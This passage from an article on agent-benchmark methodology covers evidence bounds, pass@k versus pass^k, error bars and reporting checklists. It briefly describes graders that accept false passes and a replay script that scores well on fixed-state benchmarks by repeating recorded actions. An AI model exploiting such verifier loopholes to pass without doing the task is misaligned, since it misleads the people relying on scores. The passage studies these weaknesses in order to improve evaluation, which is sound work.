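The 61.0% score may still be correct. AndroidWorld's checker reads the phone's stored data while the phone is running, so it may have graded most of those runs correctly, but nobody can confirm this afterwards. Saving a copy of the relevant data would have narrowed the range without changing the agents, the tasks or the checker.

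By contrast, almost every run in the retail part of τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, is decidable, but the reported score is too high. The figures are consistent with 300 runs, which would put the reported score 18 passes above the upper bound. If a conflict is any run where the verdict and the records disagree, the 24 conflicts must be 21 false passes and three false fails. Gao and Zhou found that the benchmark can accept runs in which a required action failed or the data ended up inconsistent.

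AppWorld's score stays at 73.3%, with nothing undecided and no conflicts. This is the best result in the table, but it is measured against AppWorld's own definition of success. A loophole in that definition would not widen the bound, and Gao and Zhou say that stricter checks still expose blind spots in the grader.

### Using evidence bounds correctly

Gao's AgentEval gives two conditions for the bound to be valid. Each undecided run must have a definite right answer, even if nobody knows it, and the settled verdicts must be correct. The bound accounts for missing evidence but not for chance in the choice of tasks or runs, so a small benchmark also needs a confidence interval.

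In the AgentEval experiments, 30 of 32 runs finished, with 23 passes, two fails and five undecided. That gives a range of 23/30 to 28/30, or 76.7% to 93.3%. The calculation excludes the two interrupted runs, which the report lists on a separate line. But the first condition fails here because, in the five undecided runs, a missing answer left the right document undefined. The range therefore shows how many verdicts were undecided, but neither end is a possible success rate for the 30 finished runs.

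Another AgentEval experiment tested the effect of missing evidence on runs whose outcomes were known. Of 192 product returns, 187 were correct. Gao withheld the evidence for 96 of them, which left 92 established successes and bounded the success rate between 47.9% and 97.9%, a range that includes the true rate of 97.4%. When Gao instead removed the required fields from copies of all 192 runs, a plain checker marked every copy as a fail, while a version that first tested whether the evidence was complete marked them all as unknown.

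*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, an evaluation library that makes this distinction in its results. If a check has no final state to read, it returns "unknown" instead of a fail. The library leaves unknown results out of the average and counts them separately.

Leaving out undecided runs avoids false fails, but the average then covers only runs with records good enough to decide. Those runs may be unusual, for example because they come from easier or harder apps. On AndroidWorld, the average would be 13 passes in 41 decided runs, or 31.7%, about half the reported score. A published average over decided runs should include the share of undecided runs beside it, and preferably the bound as well.

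### One success in twenty, or twenty in twenty

An agent's actions vary from one attempt to the next, so a single run per task says little about whether it can be relied on. Two measures summarise repeated attempts, and they answer very different questions. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the estimates are

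pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that cancels and refunds order 1042 correctly in 16 of 20 attempts has a pass@4 of almost 100% and a pass^4 of 38%.

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of Thinkingbox's 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of individual attempts and Kimi-K3, the best open model, passed 57.4%, a gap of about 9 points. Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 did so on 17.6%, a gap of about 30 points.

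Pass@k can be misleading when reported alone. For example, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its single-attempt success rate was 51.7%, and it solved only 10.9% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Its results varied between attempts on nearly four-fifths of the tasks.

Opus's failures are much more concentrated in particular tasks. It passed all 20 attempts on almost half of the tasks and averaged about 36% on the rest. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on only about 0.03% of them. A company could therefore give the agent only the kinds of task it handles every time. Opus passed 81% of attempts in retail, for instance, but only 50% in hotel and travel bookings, where GPT-5.4 passed 68%.

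At the top of the ranking, Opus scores 66.5% and GPT-5.4 scores 65.4%, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points, and Li and colleagues treat the two overall scores as compatible. Twenty attempts per task do little to reduce these errors, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

### A script that never looks at the screen

Repeating a task from the same starting state has another weakness. D'Oro and colleagues recorded successful runs by leading models and turned them into a "replay agent", a script of about one megabyte. For each task, it repeats the recorded clicks and keystrokes in order without looking at the screen.

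| Benchmark | Original model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld and MobileWorld, the script did at least as well as the model it copied. D'Oro and colleagues note that the MobileWorld comparison covers only 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks.

If the software always starts in the same state and always responds the same way, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. If the original agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ and someone records k attempts, the replay script solves the task when at least one of them succeeded, which has probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The average of this probability over all tasks is the original agent's pass@k. With pᵢ = 0.3 and ten recordings, the script solves the task 97% of the time.

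No state oracle would catch this, because the script does leave the right rows in the database. The problem is that the task never changes. DigiWorld, the team's own benchmark of 15 mobile apps, varies the stored data, the appearance and the starting screen, and the replay script's score collapses there. In the shop, changing the amounts and the order of the list would also defeat the script, and would expose an agent that relies on memory. The tester would then have to check every variant, because one that is impossible or already completed would distort the score.

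D'Oro and colleagues conclude that pass@k is the wrong measure for computer use. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can test ten candidate programs, keep the one that works, and discard the other nine without harm. A computer-use agent's attempts change the application. If the agent mistakenly refunds card B three times and correctly refunds card A on the fourth attempt, the customer and the shop are left with all four refunds.

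That is a good reason not to use pass@k as the headline score, but in training it still shows whether an agent ever earns a reward on a task. Thinkingbox reports pass@k alongside the other two measures, and the gap between them is informative.

### How wide the error bar should be

Repeated attempts can also lead people to overstate a score's precision. Sixty attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of 60 tasks, and tasks in the same app tend to succeed or fail together because they share menus and forms.

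D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark with 15 apps, eight types of task per app, 27 variants of each type and three attempts at each variant. A 95% interval should contain the true score in about 95% of repeated experiments. Intervals that accounted only for differences between attempts contained it in 17%. Also accounting for differences between variants raised this to 56%, and adding differences between task types raised it to about 95%.

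The hierarchical bootstrap keeps the set of apps fixed. Within each app, it draws task types at random with replacement, then variants within those types, then attempts within those variants. It then recalculates the average over apps. The spread of these averages over many repetitions gives the interval. A benchmark with one variant per task can skip drawing variants.

### Binary and partial scores

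Two published scores for the same benchmark may not measure the same thing. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take humans a median of about 1.6 hours. A binary score of 20.6% from June 2026 counts only tasks completed in full, while the 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's September 2026 table includes partial credit.

The scores of 20.6% and 72.6% could, in principle, come from the same set of runs, because the first is binary and the second includes partial credit. An agent that completes 20.6% of the tasks and earns about two-thirds of the credit on each of the others would get both scores. The difference therefore doesn't show that agents became three and a half times better in three months. For the same runs, a binary score can never exceed the partial one, but that is the only limit either score places on the other. Measuring progress requires grading both models under one rule, with the same task versions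 and step limits.

One argument for partial credit is that a single pass or fail can hide differences between the best agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored released runs of eight benchmarks, mostly in programming and data science, and found that this happens often. On ALE-Bench, a programming contest, the top ten agents tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human, although their contest scores differ.

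That argument is strongest when the result is a quantity, such as a contest score or the speed of a program. Whether a refund went to the right card is not a quantity, so for work like the shop's, the share of fully completed tasks should be the headline figure, with partial credit as a second figure for developers. In the AgentEval returns, ten runs completed the return correctly but failed the task as a whole, in one case because the agent didn't change a separate order for a mouse. Partial credit would let a developer see that the return worked, and the headline figure would still count the customer's unfinished request as a failure.

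### A reporting checklist

Benchmarks rarely publish enough for a reader to do any of these calculations. When Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks, none met all their criteria for reporting, and eight in ten failed to acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. For a benchmark graded from a database, the most useful items are these:

| Publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
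| The scoring rule and the number of attempts per task | Binary, partial, pass@k and pass^k scores aren't comparable |
| Both snapshots of every run, or the state diff with the rows it came from | Anyone can regrade the run, and fewer verdicts stay undecided |
| The audit log and the transcript, with screenshots | They show the order of events, who acted and what the agent told the user |
| The versions of the checker, the harness, the tasks and the application | A repaired check can change the score of an unchanged agent |
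| Invalid runs, with the cause of each and whether the tester replaced it | Dropping awkward runs can raise a score |
| Undecided runs, and the evidence bound | A missing record isn't a failed task |
| The audit sample: passes and fails checked, errors in each, and who labelled them | The reader can correct the score and judge how reliable the correction is |

A hash can show that saved files are intact, but not that they match the versions named in a report. Gao altered 48 copies of saved evidence, and a check of the hashes alone accepted 36 of them, even though they no longer matched the task specification, random seed or grading program named in the report. AuditKIT computes one fingerprint from the model, data, metrics and settings, so a change to any of them changes the fingerprint. Arora and colleagues caution that two runs with the same fingerprint can still give different results.

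The tester should settle the rules for invalid runs before the first run. Publishing a program that recalculates the score from the released files also helps. The archive behind *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* includes one that reproduces the paper's counts without a model or a benchmark server. If a benchmark's records can't be released because they contain private data or would reveal the answers, the counts can still be released.

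For the shop, with 50 tasks and ten attempts at each, a full result might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs started | 510 |
| Invalid and replaced | 10, all because the test server crashed |
| Graded runs | 300 passes, 190 fails, 10 undecided |
| Evidence bound | 60.0% to 62.0% |
| Audit | 5 of 100 passes wrong, 10 of 100 fails wrong |
| Corrected range | 60.8% to 62.8% |
| Tasks passed in all ten attempts | 19 of 50 |

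The corrected range is 304 to 314 successes in 500 runs. The lower end is 300 × 0.95 + 190 × 0.10 = 304, and the upper end counts the ten undecided runs as successes.
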